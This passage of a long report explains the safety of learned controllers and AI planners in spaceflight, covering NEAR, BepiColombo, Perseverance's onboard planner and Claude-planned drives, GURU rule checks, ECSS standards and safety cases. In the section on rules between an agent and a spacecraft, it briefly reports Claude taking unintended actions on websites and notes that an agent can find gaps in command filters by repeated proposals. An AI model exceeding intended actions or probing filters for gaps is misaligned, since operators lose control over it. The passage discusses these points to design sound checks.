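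By the formula for clean runs, one successful handover is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent, the team would need 59 successful handovers in a row. They could run most of these on the granite table by deliberately causing errors.

The cause of the failed docking also remains unknown. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the station's movement confused the robot's estimate of its position. The standard controller uses the same estimate, so a larger error of this kind could have defeated the fallback too. The network may also simply have missed. It failed in about 8 per cent of simulated runs, and if that rate applied to each of the eight flight manoeuvres independently, the chance of at least one failure would be:

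1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 49 per cent

Holding still was also easy in this case. Unlike a lander, a slow robot inside a station can wait as long as its battery lasts.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fail-safe design responds to a fault by stopping in a harmless state. A fail-operational design keeps performing the task after a fault, usually with backup equipment ready to take over. Astrobee needed only a fail-safe response for docking, because it could try again later.

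Parker Solar Probe's attitude control has to be fail-operational. Near the Sun, the heat shield must always stay between the Sun and most of the spacecraft, so the probe has to keep steering even in its safe modes. It therefore carries duplicate equipment and continuously controls its attitude, solar panels and cooling system.

A vehicle that stops its engines during a landing falls, so if a learned controller steers the descent, the backup has to finish the landing or climb away from the surface. The backup should already be running and receiving sensor data, because it may have no time to start up.

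Orbit insertion is less clear-cut because the harm depends on how the spacecraft arrives. BepiColombo, a joint European and Japanese mission, reached Mercury on 21 November 2026 during a planned loss of contact with Earth. When the signal returned, operators found that the spacecraft had entered safe mode and ended its braking burn early. The burn was planned to last 37 minutes, according to Parsonson (2026) in *BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite “Software Glitch”*.

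BepiColombo still reached a stable orbit. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* attributes the problem to a software glitch and says the spacecraft arrived more slowly than planetary missions usually do. This probably helped, because a slower arrival needs less braking. On a faster approach, the same interruption could have sent the spacecraft past Mercury.

For this reason, some missions suppress safe mode during critical events, as LADEE's team did before the spacecraft entered lunar orbit. Suppose the chance of a false alarm during the burn to enter orbit is 1 in 200, and the chance of a real fault that safe mode would fix is 1 in 2,000. If a stopped burn loses the mission, leaving safe mode enabled would lose the mission ten times as often as it saved it.

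Engineers can also suppress one check for a short time. On 20 December 1998, NEAR began a planned 15-minute burn of its main engine to match speed with Eros. The engine's normal starting jolt probably accelerated the spacecraft sideways at more than 0.15 metres per second squared. The safety limit was 0.10, so the software stopped the burn within a fraction of a second. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the jolt, or at least used a higher limit. An earlier burn had produced a similar jolt, but the team had not recognised its importance.

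### Approach paths that miss

Without the burn, NEAR flew past Eros in no danger of hitting it, coming within 4,000 kilometres and taking more than 1,000 pictures. Engineers can plan for a loss of thrust by choosing a passively safe path, on which the spacecraft would then miss its target.

Suppose a craft 1,000 metres from a space station is approaching at 1 metre per second, aimed at a point 50 metres clear of the station's side. An error of up to 0.02 metres per second in its sideways speed could carry it 20 metres off course on the way. Even with no thrust or working software, it would still miss the station by at least 30 metres.

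This calculation ignores orbital motion, which bends the path of a craft coasting near a target. Engineers can use that motion to make a longer-lasting safe path. They place the craft in a slightly different orbit so that, seen from the target, it swings up and down and from side to side once per orbit. If each swing reaches 100 metres and they are a quarter of an orbit out of step, then:

distance from the target's track = √((100 cos θ)² + (100 sin θ)²) = 100 metres

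Here θ is the angle the craft has travelled around its orbit. The distance is the same for every θ, so the craft circles the line along which the target is moving and never crosses it. If a small error raises the centre of this circle by 10 metres, the craft drifts about 94 metres parallel to that line in each orbit but stays at least 90 metres from it. Air resistance and other small forces slowly distort the path, so operators eventually have to correct it.

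The last few metres of a docking cannot be passively safe, because the path has to end at the target. Designers can make the craft approach slowly enough that an unplanned contact does no damage, or fit backup thrusters that can push it away. A learned controller could fly the outer part of the approach with much weaker guarantees than it would need for the final metres.

### Handing over control

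The switch must happen inside the backup's safe set, the states from which it can recover. Designers also have to allow for the time when neither controller is in charge. NEAR's backup attitude computer took seven to nine seconds to start, and nothing controlled the wheels or thrusters during that time.

The inspection craft from earlier shows how much a delay in starting the backup matters. After 20 seconds of thrust, the craft is three metres from the station, closing at 0.2 metres per second, and needs two metres to stop. If it coasts for nine seconds while its backup starts, it travels 1.8 metres and has only 1.2 metres left to brake. It then hits the station at about 0.13 metres per second, even though the monitor and the braking program both work correctly.

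On NEAR, the handover did more harm than the false alarm. The spacecraft had been using its larger thrusters to control its attitude during the burn. When the burn stopped, the software immediately used them to start turning the spacecraft towards the Sun at about one degree per second. After 24 seconds, a prepared script cut power to the thrusters and the reaction wheels took over. The spacecraft was turning too fast for the wheels to stop it in time, so it swung past the Sun.

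The script also lacked the commands needed to select the wheels for control. The thrusters came back on to remove the excess momentum. After removing it, the software briefly used them to steer again, which added momentum. The thrusters then ran past a 300-second limit, and a protection rule switched to the backup attitude computer.

That switch restored the correct setting, and in simulations the spacecraft soon settled down, but in flight it did not. The rule switched between the two attitude computers five times, at 300-second intervals, and then stopped switching, as designed. This also removed the limit on how long the thrusters could fire, and most of the lost fuel was probably burned in the hours that followed. NEAR was silent for 27 hours and used 29 kilograms of fuel.

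Hoffman and colleagues never fully explained the later events, partly because a drop in voltage had switched off the data recorders and erased their memory. They found that the team had simulated the successful burn beforehand but not an aborted one. Later simulations of aborts all showed the script's harmful effect. They believe that without that error, NEAR could probably have used a backup burn and entered orbit in January 1999 as planned, instead of arriving 13 months late.

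Testing the backup controller is more important when the main controller is learned, because a learned controller may leave the spacecraft in states that a conventional one would never reach. Engineers can run the learned controller in simulation until the monitor cuts it off, record the spacecraft's state, and start the backup from there. They should repeat this for many cutoffs, including some with a failed sensor or thruster.

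Designers have to prevent rapid switching between the learned controller and its fallback. One method is to set different thresholds for leaving and returning. Suppose the learned controller loses control when the pointing error exceeds 10 degrees. If it regains control as soon as the error falls below 10, an error that swings between 9 and 11 degrees causes a switch on every swing. If the error must instead stay below 3 degrees for a minute, the same swings cause only one switch. A stricter rule requires approval from the ground before the spacecraft returns to a more capable mode. NEAR's design was supposed to follow this rule, but its backup computer could hand control back to the main flight computer after starting up.

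Human approval has its own risks. In June 1998, operators were recovering SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun, from safe mode when two gyroscopes disagreed about its roll rate (NASA, 2013). The flight operations manager decided that the gyroscope reporting a fast roll was faulty and had it shut down, but the other one was not spinning. When the onboard computer took control again, it fired the thrusters based on wrong information, and SOHO spun out of control and re-entered safe mode. A simple check that each gyroscope was running before the handover could have caught the mistake.

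### The cost of unneeded safe modes

Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, studied 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft. In the simplest model that they fitted to these records, a spacecraft enters safe mode about once every 245 days on average and takes about 56 hours to recover. The share of time lost is:

56 ÷ (245 × 24) ≈ 1 per cent

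This is about three and a half days a year, but a bad run can lose much more. In simulations of a six-year Mars mission with the same model, 99.7 per cent of runs lost no more than about 82 days in total.

The model treats safe-mode entries as independent, which is not always realistic. In April 2025, Juno entered safe mode about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter and again 45 minutes after it, according to Pasadena Now's *JPL Engineers Restore NASA’s Juno Spacecraft After Safe Mode Events at Jupiter* (2025). Missions also differ widely in how often they enter safe mode. JPL's *Engineers assessing Cassini spacecraft* reports only two entries in more than six years at Saturn.

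The timing of an interruption can matter more than its length. Cassini's second entry into safe mode meant it was likely to lose the observations from a flyby of the moon Titan, though 53 more Titan flybys were planned. A spacecraft with an ion engine may need to thrust for weeks or months, so an interruption can delay its arrival or use up fuel reserves.

These figures include necessary safe-mode entries as well as false alarms. In February 2018, for example, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter spent eight days in safe mode after detecting an unexpectedly low battery voltage (JPL, *Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Mission Status Report*, 2018). Such a warning may justify losing eight days of science.

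A learned controller could add many more interruptions if every cut-off led to safe mode. Ten cut-offs a year, at 56 hours each, would interrupt the mission for about 23 days. If a standard controller handled nine of them in an hour each, and only the tenth led to safe mode, the total would be 65 hours, or less than three days.

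## Checking plans written by planners and language models

A plan lists actions for later, so people or software can read all of it, simulate it and reject it before any action starts. Rejecting a plan usually causes only a delay. Filters and fallback modes, by contrast, often have to act within seconds, because a thruster command takes effect as soon as the hardware receives it.

A plan checker needs a set of constraints and a model that predicts how each action changes the spacecraft's state. For actions a₁ to aₙ and a starting state s₀, it calculates:

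s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on up to sₙ

The plan passes if each action is possible when its turn comes and every constraint holds throughout. Suppose a rover's battery starts at 60 per cent and must never fall below 40 per cent. Here are two plans with the same four actions:

| Step | First plan | Battery afterwards | Second plan | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive | 45% | Drive | 45% |
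| 2 | Take pictures | 35% | Recharge | 65% |
| 3 | Recharge | 55% | Take pictures | 55% |
| 4 | Transmit | 47% | Transmit | 47% |

Both end with the same charge, but the checker rejects the first because it breaks the limit at step 2.

Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. Twenty activities can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, but checking one order takes only 20 predictions. The checker can therefore be much simpler than the planner, and it works the same way whether the plan came from a search program, a language model or a person. This arrangement resembles the Simplex pattern, in which a simpler, trusted component decides whether to accept what an untrusted one proposes.

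Planning ahead also removes the time pressure of live control. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose AI models drive a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot. The car could keep moving while a model was thinking. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. A model that plans a route the day before can take as long as it needs, but something else has to deal with whatever the vehicle meets on the way.

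### Perseverance's Onboard Planner

For more than two years after landing, the Perseverance rover followed a master sequence that fixed the times of its activities, naps and heating. Operators could not predict exactly how long an activity would take, so they allowed plenty of time. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the older Curiosity rover, whose activities finished more than 20 per cent early on average. The rover then stayed awake and used energy until the next start time.

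On 5 October 2023 a program called the Onboard Planner took over the schedule. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes it as a search-based system. It uses no trained network. Operators send it up to 100 activities, with priorities, permitted times and any dependencies between them. They also set limits such as a minimum battery charge and a maximum power draw. The planner then builds a schedule as follows:

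1. Take the activity with the highest priority that it has not yet considered.
2. Find the times that satisfy the activity's own constraints.
3. Check whether the necessary heating, energy and waking time also fit.
4. If they do, place the activity. If not, leave it out.
5. Move on to the next activity without changing any earlier placement.

Engineers call the method "non-backtracking" because of its last step. The method saves computing time, which is scarce because the planner shares a slow, radiation-hardened processor with many critical programs. JPL engineers wanted the planner to produce each schedule in less than about 30 seconds. They also limited how often it can run, so that the other software gets enough processor time.

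The simple method also made the planner easier to analyse. The team showed that each part of the scheduler does a limited amount of work, and so proved that the scheduler always finishes (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). To help with the proof, they replaced an open-ended calculation of heating times with a table lookup.

The disadvantage is that the planner can miss a better schedule. Suppose a one-hour set of pictures has top priority and can happen any time between 10:00 and 14:00. A three-hour drive has second priority and must happen between 10:00 and 13:00. If the planner schedules the pictures for 10:00, the drive no longer fits, so the planner leaves it out. Moving the pictures to 13:00 would make room for both, but the planner never changes their time once it is set. Operators can solve this by giving the drive top priority. To help them choose priorities, Gaines and colleagues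 developed a prototype that simulates a plan many times with different activity durations.

A second program adjusts start times without rebuilding the schedule, so an activity can start early if the one before it ends early, or wait if it runs long. Larger deviations trigger a new schedule. Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, according to Chien.

### How engineers tested the planner

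These revisions make the planner hard to test because each one can change what happens during the rest of the day. Even if each of 16 revisions had only two possible results, there would be 65,536 possible sequences of results.

Testers can't avoid this problem by trying only the longest duration for each activity. Motors and instruments need warming before use, and the Martian morning is colder than midday. If one activity finishes early and the planner moves up another that needs heating, the rover may need more energy than if everything had run on schedule.

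The test campaign began in October 2021, after the team had operated Perseverance on Mars for months. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes 32 groups of tests that covered 154 requirements. Most ran the flight software on a simulated rover at six times normal speed. The team also reran plans that Perseverance had already carried out, this time with the planner in control.

One set of tests used a chain of four activities, A to D. In one test, the planner could not schedule C because C's commands were missing. D never ran if operators had specified that it must wait until C had "finished", but it did run if they had specified "finished or not scheduled". The planner followed its instructions in both cases, so operators need to know exactly which condition they mean.

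The campaign found 57 anomalies. For each one, the team either corrected the software or found a workaround, such as a new rule for operators. Several critical anomalies involved heating, where the planner has to work closely with the rover's temperature control software.

The team then introduced the planner gradually. They tried basic functions on Mars three times between May and July 2023 and held a final rehearsal in August with a near-identical rover on Earth. The first full release could stretch or compress the schedule but kept the activities in the same order. A later release could add optional activities when energy was left over.

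By 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days. Chien reports very few anomalies in flight, none of which forced a return to the old method. The earlier formula for clean runs puts the chance that a plan would force such a return below about 0.8 per cent, if the plans are independent and conditions stay similar. This is much stronger evidence from space than exists for any learned controller, but it excludes smaller faults that operators could work around.

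Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) says that idle time has fallen significantly. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that optional activities added about 7.7 per cent to the planned work. The rover also needs fewer days just for recharging. Chien considers this the more valuable gain, and it may explain why the overall figure is higher.

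### The drives planned with Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove along two routes planned by a language model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how engineers used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, to choose waypoints, the points along a route where the rover takes up new instructions. Human drivers normally choose them. Claude did this on Earth, before the engineers sent the commands to Mars.

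Claude received high-resolution orbital images and data on the ground's slope. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

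JPL's engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a simulated copy of the Perseverance rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. This was a very detailed check of each drive, but not a test of 500,000 drives or of many kinds of ground. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

JPL says that Claude created the route without input from human route planners and doesn't mention any later changes, but Anthropic says the drivers made minor ones. The drivers had ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, that showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided that part of the route more finely. Sand can end a mission; the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

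Perseverance can also protect itself from some bad waypoints. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the rover has driven about three-quarters of its total distance while mapping the ground ahead and steering around obstacles. In this mode it also avoids keep-out zones that human planners have marked. JPL's animation of the second Claude-planned drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths, so Claude chose where to go and conventional software steered.

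### What human review leaves unproved

The two drives tested Claude, the simulation, the human drivers and the rover's own steering together. Two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent for that combined system, and they provide even less evidence about how safe Claude's routes would be without review.

Suppose p is the chance that Claude's route is dangerous, and c is the share of dangerous routes that reviewers catch. Then:

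chance that a dangerous route reaches the rover = p × (1 − c)

If 10 per cent of routes are dangerous and reviewers catch 95 per cent of them, one route in 200 reaches the rover with a dangerous error. The result is the same if only 1 per cent are dangerous and reviewers catch half. The flight records would look alike, but without review the first planner would send the rover a dangerous route ten times as often as the second.

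Without risking a rover, engineers could estimate how often generated routes contain dangerous errors. They could save each route before anyone edits it, then have drivers record which changes were necessary for safety and which were matters of taste. They could also include old routes where a rover ran into trouble. If 300 unedited routes over one kind of terrain contained no dangerous errors, the rate of such errors on that terrain would probably be below 1 per cent.

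Anthropic says the engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time it takes to plan a route. That would help a busy team. But if most of Claude's routes are good, reviewers may start checking them less carefully, and c would then fall just as the team came to rely on Claude more.

### Putting rules between an AI agent and a spacecraft

General-purpose agents sometimes do things nobody wanted. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. An agent that can send commands to a spacecraft therefore needs a check that it cannot skip.

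Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a design for such checks, developed by their company, MSBAI. GURU is a system of many specialised software agents for engineering and operations. It handles a request roughly as follows:

1. A language model turns a person's request into a structured record, with a type and unit for each value.
2. Specialised learned models predict what will happen and propose actions.
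3. A rules engine checks each important action, and its predicted effect, against fixed limits.
4. A validated program, such as one that calculates orbits from known physics, confirms the result or rejects it.

If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it, switches to a fallback or refers it to a person, depending on how serious the problem is. The language model can help people state what they want and review the evidence, but it does not make important operating decisions.

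Some rules interact, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a spacecraft's camera and antenna face the same way, and a plan orders it to photograph a moon while transmitting to Earth, which is in another direction. Each action is possible alone, but no orientation allows both. GURU checks interacting rules with a satisfiability solver, a program that works out whether any combination of values can meet all the conditions.

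The software removes any plan that breaks a rule before comparing the rest, so a high score on other criteria cannot make up for the danger. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

Grosvenor and colleagues contrast this with ordinary agent software, in which the same language model, or a similar one, often judges the plan. The judge may miss the same errors as the planner. Claude's criticism of its own route was a check of this kind, while JPL's simulation and human drivers were independent of Claude. Grosvenor and colleagues accept that good agent software can also use outside checkers, but the important question is whether those checkers can refuse an action.

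### What the GURU tests covered

The clearest test of GURU's rules comes from aircraft design. The software generated grids for simulating airflow around 312 aircraft surfaces, and the team measured how well the grids captured the thin layer of air next to the surface. The full system scored 98 per cent, but the score fell to 85 per cent without the symbolic rules.

Removing learned parts of the system lowered the score more, by 23 points in one case and 18 in another. The test also used an earlier grid generator. The test shows that rules can improve the quality of engineering work, but not how reliably they would stop a dangerous command.

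GURU's space work includes estimating the risk of collisions in orbit. A learned model working under a validated orbit calculation scored highest of five methods, including language models trained for the task. The company also demonstrated, in stages, a process that turns radar data on falling debris into avoidance advice, using a re-entry in 2026. These are decision-support tasks, and Grosvenor and colleagues say that their applications are not equally mature as demonstrations for certification.

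A more direct test for a spacecraft would be to give the checker several hundred dangerous plans and count how many it accepts. Engineers should also give it safe plans, since a checker that rejects everything would also accept none of the dangerous ones. Some of the dangerous plans should come from an agent that has been given the reasons its earlier attempts failed. As Wan and colleagues showed for command filters, an agent can eventually find a gap by making repeated proposals, so it would make sense to limit retries and alert a person when the agent reaches the limit.

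### Errors in the model used for checking

A checker can approve a bad plan when its model of the world is wrong. In 2024 Perseverance's planners chose a route up the rim of Jezero Crater that included a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The slope looked like ground that rovers had crossed before, so the team expected an easy climb. Maimone and colleagues report that the ground was much looser than expected and that many drives stopped early because the wheels slipped too much.

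Engineers measure slip like this:

slip = 1 − (distance travelled ÷ distance the wheels would cover without slipping)

At another sandy site, slip exceeded 94 per cent, so a rover that turned its wheels far enough to cover 100 metres would move less than 6 metres. A simulation that assumed 20 per cent slip would predict 80 metres. On the crater rim, the rover stopped the drives when slip reached its limits. The team then tried driving across the slope and driving backwards, and eventually reached firmer ground.

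To follow a route on an orbital map, a rover must also know its position on that map. Perseverance has a newer program that finds this position by comparing the rover's pictures with pictures from orbit. The program runs on a commercial processor with some faulty memory, so the rover runs it more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026, the first run failed because of a memory error, but the next two agreed. Comparing results catches random memory errors, but both runs could give the same wrong position if the map were wrong.

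### Unstated goals and unwise plans

A checker enforces only the goals that someone has written down. Perseverance's SHERLOC instrument, which studies the chemistry of rocks, has a minimum operating temperature and a separate ideal temperature. Operators used to schedule long heating periods to make sure it reached the minimum, and Chien says it often went past the ideal temperature as a result. Those plans met the written requirement but produced worse measurements than necessary. When the rover is warmer than expected, the Onboard Planner can start the heating later or take the measurement sooner.

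A plan can also satisfy every rule and still be risky because it leaves no room for delay. Suppose a set of pictures usually takes 40 minutes but takes 70 on one day in ten, and the drive that follows must start within an hour of the first picture. A check that uses the usual duration will approve the plan, and the rover will miss its drive on one day in ten. Operators can add a rule that stops the pictures after 55 minutes. Chien suggests that software with a model of how much durations vary could warn operators about such plans.

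Reviewers of a language model's plan could ask what would happen if each important assumption were wrong. They could also compare the plan with several alternatives, because a pass-or-fail check won't show whether a much better plan was available. Goals that nobody has thought to write down are harder to find, which is one of the main reasons to keep people involved.

### The dispute over ground approval

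Perseverance's operators approve a set of activities and limits, and the rover chooses the exact schedule. Some companies want to give spacecraft more autonomy. AstroForge says Autonomy-1 will complete "its entire mission after separation without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). According to the Ukrainian site Футуро, in *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, AstroForge's own control system, Solo, will run the mission. The company's chief executive says Solo will take the human operator out of the control process.

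The best argument for removing human approval is that some missions don't have time to wait for it. Gaines and colleagues describe a proposed lander for Jupiter's moon Europa that would last about 30 days and be out of contact with Earth for at least 42 hours in every 84. If the lander needed approval at a random moment, it would wait more than ten hours on average for contact to resume. Twenty such requests would use up almost nine of its 30 days, not counting the signal's travel time or the time people need to decide.

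Future missions can also build on past experience with onboard planning. After a six-month trial, an onboard planner became part of the main operations system of NASA's Earth Observing One satellite, and it flew for more than a dozen years. More recently, ESA's *Deep space first* reports that the agency's Hera asteroid mission fired its thrusters to change course without supervision from the ground. This was a first for a European deep-space mission, though it involved only a single manoeuvre.

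People, however, can deal with situations that the rules don't cover. In late 2024 Perseverance reached a 75-metre stretch of ground too featureless for it to track its movement in pictures. It stopped on two drives. For the third, operators turned off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the rover could free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the earlier drives had shown that the ground was firm. Without commands from Earth, the rover might have stayed there unless it already had a rule for this situation.

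Human approval doesn't always make a mission more cautious. In March 2025 operators noticed that a rock was too uneven to meet their guidelines for placing the drill. A strict onboard rule would have blocked the drilling, but the operators went ahead because the scientists were very interested in the rock. The drill's supports slipped, which ended the attempt.

Separating approval from override resolves much of the dispute. A spacecraft can act without waiting for approval and still accept a command to stop. Grosvenor and colleagues include a human with the power to override among their five requirements for AI in safety-critical work. DART's operators had no such power, because the spacecraft could not receive commands. Autonomy-1 could fly without commands from the ground and still carry a working command receiver in case something went wrong.

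Whether to give up approval also depends on what the spacecraft is worth and whether anyone can replace it. Suppose a mission has a 2 per cent chance of early failure with ground approval, and would do 20 per cent more work without it. If q is the chance of early failure without approval, and an early failure means no useful work, then removing approval increases the expected amount of work when:

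(1 − q) × 1.2 > 0.98

This holds for any q below about 18 per cent. A company that can build another small spacecraft might accept those odds. NASA would be much less likely to accept them for Perseverance, which Chien describes as a one-of-a-kind asset worth several billion dollars. Either would need an estimate of q, and one successful flight of Autonomy-1 would provide very little evidence for one.

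## Standards, safety cases and the flight evidence so far

Before software controls a spacecraft, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Engineers usually start with the harm a fault could do, because software that could kill an astronaut needs much stronger evidence than software that could spoil a picture.

### Software criticality levels

ESA, national space agencies and industry associations maintain common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) sets out the European system for grading software. Engineers rate each function by the worst consequence of its failure, then check for a compensating provision, meaning something else that would prevent that consequence.

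| Worst consequence if the function fails | Software level with no compensating provision | Software level with one |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | – |

A compensating provision can be hardware, an operating procedure or more software. If it is software, it takes the level that the main software would have had without it.

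Suppose a learned controller steers a cargo craft towards a crewed station, where a collision could kill someone. With no protection, the controller is level A, which carries the heaviest burden of proof. Adding a filter that overrides dangerous commands lowers the controller to level B but makes the filter level A. The heaviest burden of proof then applies to a much simpler program that engineers can inspect, instead of a network they can't.

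Any software that the filter needs is also assigned the filter's level. If a neural network estimates the range to the station from camera images and the filter relies on that estimate, the network is part of the compensating provision and becomes level A too. A second filter might make a collision less likely, but it would not lower the controller to level C, because the controller's level depends only on whether at least one provision exists.

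### The European handbook

ECSS limits its advice to levels B, C and D. In the docking example, the handbook covers the learned controller but not the filter or a network that supplies the filter's data. It concentrates on networks that learn from existing data and discusses reinforcement learning only briefly, although that method produced the controllers that flew on Astrobee and InnoCube. It leaves out onboard training, which the working group thought unlikely in the near future.

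ECSS advises engineers to consider whether they need machine learning, and generally to avoid it when equations already describe the problem. If they do need it, ECSS recommends trying the simplest suitable model first and checking that the data cover the whole operating envelope, including the worst cases.

Engineers then split the data into three parts: one to train the network, one to compare versions of it, and one for the final test. They run the final test only once, because a network repeatedly adjusted to pass a test may do worse on new data. A typical split is 80, 10 and 10 per cent, but with more than a million examples, 1 per cent may be enough for the final test.

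ECSS suggests further tests with unfamiliar inputs, deliberately misleading inputs and flipped memory bits. If engineers compress the network to fit the flight computer, they should repeat the tests on the compressed version, because compression can change its outputs.

At a minimum, engineers should also do a failure mode analysis, as InnoCube's team did. Engineers can treat the network as a black box and examine what happens if its output is missing, wrong or late, or if its input is incomplete or out of range.

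### The handbook's safety cage

InnoCube's engineers based their Safety Cage on a more general design in the handbook, in which engineers define a warning region around the catastrophic states. When the spacecraft enters that region, a rule either blocks a change, such as a further rise in pressure, or forces one, such as opening a valve.

ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander that uses a network to estimate its altitude and decide when to fire its engine. If the network overestimates the altitude, the engine fires late and the lander may crash. If it underestimates the altitude, the engine fires early and wastes fuel, but the lander can survive this if it carries enough. The cage should therefore guard mainly against overestimates.

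A conventional program estimates the altitude at the same time. If the two estimates disagree, the safety software checks whether the network's input resembles its training data and selects which estimate to use. It can give the conventional estimate more weight as the lander nears the surface.

The safety cage's decision to reject an estimate from the network needs as much testing as the estimates themselves. The ispace lander crashed after its software rejected a correct altitude reading, and a cage that wrongly rejects a correct estimate could also cause a crash. The network and the cage could also fail together if they used the same faulty sensor. For level B software, ECSS suggests limiting how much the two share power supplies, memory and data connections.

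To avoid common-cause failures, ECSS also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." This is hard to follow when a guard relies on camera images, but designers can sometimes use a simpler sensor instead. A laser rangefinder, for example, can measure the distance to a space station without image recognition.

ECSS expects that better verification methods will eventually make the cage unnecessary for some networks. That still looks distant, because no tool in the 2026 verification competition could prove that a docking network would stay within its speed limit from every permitted starting state.

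### Binding rules in Europe and the United States

A contract can oblige a supplier to meet the requirements in a standard, while a handbook gives optional advice on how to meet them. ECSS acknowledges that its existing software quality requirements do not suit learning systems. In 2024 neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished a standard for AI, so each project had to define its own.

ECSS tells projects to follow the ordinary software standards as far as possible and leave out activities that make no sense for a neural network. This flexibility is useful but can leave gaps. For example, a team that drops line-by-line code review because there are no meaningful lines to read needs other evidence to replace what the review would have provided.

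NASA similarly sets out its software engineering requirements in NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), which expires on 8 March 2027, and publishes an online handbook with practical guidance on meeting them. The handbook now has separate topics on AI in software engineering and AI in software assurance, the work of checking that software is safe and reliable.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* extends the guidance to matters such as uncertainty, human oversight and changes in performance over time. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) also states that AI creates difficulties conventional software does not, and emphasises training data quality.

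This guidance does not change the requirements. Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* that neither NASA's nor the European software standards account for machine learning. A successor to NPR 7150.2D could make some of the new guidance binding.

Some existing rules still help. NASA's requirement to detect accidental changes to memory, for example, is also useful for a network's stored weights.

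### Building a safety case

No standard specifies how much evidence a learned system needs, so a project has to make its own argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its three parts as claims about the system or its surroundings, evidence from observations and tests, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claims.

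Gasperski and colleagues are developing a safety case for MDA Space, a company that builds and supports robots in orbit. Operators on the ground check the robots' data for signs of a fault, with help from simple rules. The company wants to add an AI model to look for complex faults that the operators and rules might miss. The guiding principle is that adding the AI should make the system safer.

Their case has two main branches, which the table shows in simplified form.

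| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's actions have limits | It displays its results to operators, who make the decisions | The design of the ground system |
| The AI reduces the overall risk | It can find faults that others miss, while the rules and manual checks continue | Tests of the AI and training for operators |

Gasperski and colleagues also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. An important one is that operators may become complacent and check the data less carefully. If operators and rules together catch a share h of faults, and the AI catches a share a of the rest, then:

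share of faults caught = h + (1 − h) × a

Suppose operators and rules catch 90 per cent of faults without the AI. If the AI catches 80 per cent of the rest, the total rises to 98 per cent. The operators and rules could then fall to 50 per cent before the whole system caught fewer faults than it did without the AI. But if the AI tends to miss the same faults as they do and catches only 20 per cent of the rest, any fall below 87.5 per cent would make the system worse. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how people behave when they work with the AI, as well as tests of the AI alone.

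A safety case for a learned controller in flight could not rely on people to make the decisions. Engineers might claim that the docking craft will never hit the station and argue that a filter overrides every dangerous command. They would need evidence, such as thruster tests and measurements of the range sensor's error, for each of the filter's assumptions.

### Early test results from MDA Space

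The MDA Space team tried metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input and specify how the output should respond. For example, if the AI correctly classifies an event as normal, it should still do so when the data shift by one second. This lets testers create many new test cases from one whose answer they already know.

The team wrote 15 such rules. In preliminary results for five of them, the best models failed 30 of 150 tests on each rule. A shift of only one second caused some of the failures. The results show that the AI did not always behave as the engineers expected, but they do not show how often it would be wrong in operation.

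The team also used combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of values for any chosen number of inputs. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight possible combinations, but these four tests cover every pair of values:

| Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |

In conventional software, tests that cover all combinations of up to six inputs find about 99 per cent of defects. Researchers do not yet know whether this holds for neural networks, whose errors may depend on many inputs at once.

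Gasperski and colleagues report that the models passed all 21 tests that covered one input at a time, but only about 96 per cent of the 441 tests that covered pairs. Pass rates were similar for larger combinations. However, the reported rates imply that nearly all the test cases contained a fault, so the tests provide very little evidence about false alarms.

### Validation in 203 papers

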